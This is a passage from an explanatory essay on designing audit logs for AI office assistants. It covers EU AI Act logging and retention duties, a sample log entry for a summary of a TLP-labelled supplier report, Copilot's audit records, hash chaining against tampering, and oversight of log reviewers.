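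The articles don't require a record of each document's sharing label, and they don't mention the documents that a model opened, the permission it used or the person who received its answer. The Act is mainly about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and breaking a promise to a supplier normally harms none of these. An assistant that summarizes incident reports isn't high-risk merely because the reports are confidential, so Ruth's company could comply with the Act without logging her request.

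The result could be different for a hiring system that shows one applicant's medical details to the wrong manager. That disclosure may well be a risk to fundamental rights, and a log that couldn't reveal it would arguably fail the first purpose in Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues for a broad reading of this kind, on the grounds that a log of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls isn't enough where people and AI systems work together, because serious failures often come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody carried out. No court has had to decide the point, since the duty hasn't taken effect.

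Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and must treat them as confidential. The source of a labelled document has no right under these articles to obtain the logs.

### A log entry for Ruth's request

A company that wants to enforce sharing labels therefore has to design its own log. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to summarize the supplier's report and send the summary to Owen, and the software lets the message through. A useful entry might look like this:

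| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and request number | Monday 09:12, request 4821 | Which actions belong to the same request? |
| Person | Ruth | Who asked for the summary? |
| Role | Responder | Which permission opened the report, and who else has it? |
| Agent | Office assistant, version 7 | Did Ruth open the report, or did the assistant? |
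| Documents opened | Supplier's report, customer list | Where could the summary's contents have come from? |
| Labels | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, response team only; Internal | Which restrictions applied at the time? |
| Policy version | 14 | Which rule did the software apply? |
| Decision | Reading allowed, sending allowed | Did the message go out? |
| Destination | Message to Owen | Who received it? |

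A month later, the supplier asks whether its report has left the response team. The log entry shows that a summary written with access to the report went to Owen. Version 14 of the policy required only that the recipient work for the company, because nobody had turned the line the supplier added into a rule. The software worked as configured, so the company has to correct the policy.

The less obvious fields matter most when something has changed since Monday. By the time the supplier asks, the company may be using version 17, which does enforce the added line. Without the version number in the log, a reviewer would probably conclude that the software had failed to apply the rule and would look for a bug that doesn't exist. The log also has to include a copy of the label as it stood on Monday. If the supplier has since published the report and changed its label to TLP:CLEAR, looking up the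 current label would make the message to Owen seem harmless.

Even a complete entry doesn't prove that Owen learned anything restricted. The assistant had both the report and the customer list open, and the summary might have used only the list. Information-flow control would treat the summary as restricted anyway, but somebody has to look at the text to establish what Owen read. The entry also doesn't record what he did with the message afterwards.

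Real requests are more complicated than this one. An agent may open 200 files and try several tools before it answers, so it is easier to write one entry for each step and link the entries by request number. Blocked attempts belong in the log too, since fifty refusals in a minute may be the first sign that somebody has taken over an account or that a role lacks a permission it needs.

### What Copilot records

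Microsoft's documentation describes an audit record for each exchange with Copilot. Compared with the sample entry, it covers the reading side well and the sending side poorly:

| Field in the sample | Copilot's audit record |
| --- | --- |
| Time and request number | Time, and identifiers for the conversation and its messages |
| Person | The user's account |
| Role | No role that explains the access |
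| Agent | The application, and the agent if the user called one |
| Documents opened | Files and other resources that Copilot accessed |
| Labels | An identifier for each file's sensitivity label |
| Policy version | Details of a policy that restricted a file, but no version of the rules that allowed one |
| Decision | The status of access to each resource |
| Destination | Where the conversation took place, but not where the answer went later |

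Like Copilot's access checks, the label field covers only the organisation's own labels, not a supplier's TLP marking. If Ruth copies the answer into an email, the mail system may log the message, but a reviewer has to match that log entry to the record of the answer by person and time. If she sent twelve emails that morning, the reviewer would have to guess which one contained the answer.

In 2025 researchers found that some of Copilot's audit records were incomplete, and Microsoft fixed the fault.

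### Altered entries and missing ones

A reviewer can't notice a missing entry just by reading the log, and an altered entry may look normal. Missing and altered entries need different remedies.

The usual defence against alteration is to link the entries. The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the input changes, from each entry together with the previous hash:

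hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n − 1))

If an administrator later replaces "Owen" with "Ruth" in entry 500, hash 500 and every hash after it no longer match. The administrator could recalculate them all or delete the end of the log. To prevent this, the company can send the latest hash every hour to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an external auditor. The auditor only has to keep the hashes and doesn't need to see the entries.

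Linking cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote. The best check is a second log from a different system. The document store records every file it opens, so each file it opens for the assistant should also appear in the assistant's log. If the store lists 1,000 such openings and the assistant's log has 988, twelve are missing, and the shared request numbers identify them. A company can also make occasional harmless requests and confirm that each produces a complete record.

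Somebody also has to decide what the assistant should do when the log is unavailable. An office can block access to restricted files until the log works again, but a hospital or an army in combat probably shouldn't. During the July exercise, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of NGC2. A tablet could store its log entries and upload them later, but they would be lost if the enemy captured it first.

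Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter the systems' use or outputs. That presumably covers an intruder who edits the log. It less clearly covers the company's own administrator, who isn't an outsider and often has the best opportunity to edit it.

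### How long to keep the records

Leaks are often discovered late. CISA stated that its acting director last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, and Senator Grassley requested the records in a letter on 5 February 2026. The AI Act doesn't apply to that case, but if the department had kept its logs for only the Act's six-month minimum, the last entries would have expired in mid-January, about three weeks before the letter.

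Microsoft's standard audit service keeps records for 180 days by default, according to its documentation, and customers can pay for longer periods. The Act's minimum is six months, which is always at least 181 days, so a company relying on these records to meet it would fall short by at least a day unless it extended the period.

Keeping logs longer has a drawback, because the log itself is sensitive. Even if Brenda couldn't open "Restructuring Final V3", she would learn a good deal from an entry showing that the personnel director had opened it. An access log therefore needs restrictions at least as strict as those on the documents it names. The Bell-LaPadula rules suit this well, since they let a program append to a file it isn't allowed to read.

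### The text of prompts

It is harder to decide whether to store the prompts. They can show that Ruth asked for a summary "without the confidential parts", which would count strongly in her favor. But prompts can also contain private matters, such as a request for sick leave or a complaint about a manager. A logged answer that quotes the incident report also creates another copy of that text. Staff who expect someone to read their prompts may switch to a private account on a public chatbot, where the company has no log.

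Microsoft's audit record identifies the messages but leaves out their text, which is stored separately and can be searched by compliance staff with the right permissions. This seems a good arrangement, and it lets a company keep the record and the text for different periods. A company might keep the audit entries for two years and the text for 60 days, or longer if there is an investigation. It might also let a reviewer open the text only when a second person approves.

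A more cautious option is to store a hash instead of the text. If a summary turns up on a website, the company can calculate its hash and search the log for a match. The search fails if someone has changed a single word. Hashing also protects short texts poorly, because anyone who can read the log can compute the hash of "yes" or of each employee's name and compare it with the logged hashes.

European employers also have duties towards the people recorded in the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to carry out a data protection impact assessment where data protection law requires one. Data protection law can also override the six-month retention period, and could shorten it as well as lengthen it, since that law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

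### Who reviews the reviewers

People who read access logs can learn which files the lawyers opened last week and who has been asking about redundancy pay. They are as likely to be curious as the hospital employees who looked up a colleague. Their searches should therefore go into a second log, which they can read but not change, and somebody from another department should check it. That person could misuse the second log too, but it is much smaller and less interesting because it contains only the searches of a few reviewers. The chain of reviewers has to end with people whom the organisation trusts or whom an outside authority can question.

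Reviewers can also fail to read the logs. The articles require companies to keep them, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, but nothing requires anyone to read a fixed share of the entries. A manager can test reviewers by planting a few improper accesses to decoy files, for example five. A reviewer who misses half of such cases has a 1 in 32 chance of finding all five, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that a reviewer is paying attention.

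Many companies will want software to do the first review of access logs, despite the false alarms that make this difficult in hospitals. That software might itself be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work, and a program that scores employees for suspicious access comes close to that description. If it qualifies, the company will have to keep logs of the program's operation for at least six months and tell staff about the program.

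The supplier can't see any of these logs. Ruth's company could send it an extract with only the entries for the supplier's report, replacing employees' names with their roles. The supplier could then see that the contents had left the response team, and ask for the account manager's name if it needed to. Neither TLP nor the AI Act requires the company to send an extract, so the supplier would have to put that requirement in the contract before it sends the report.
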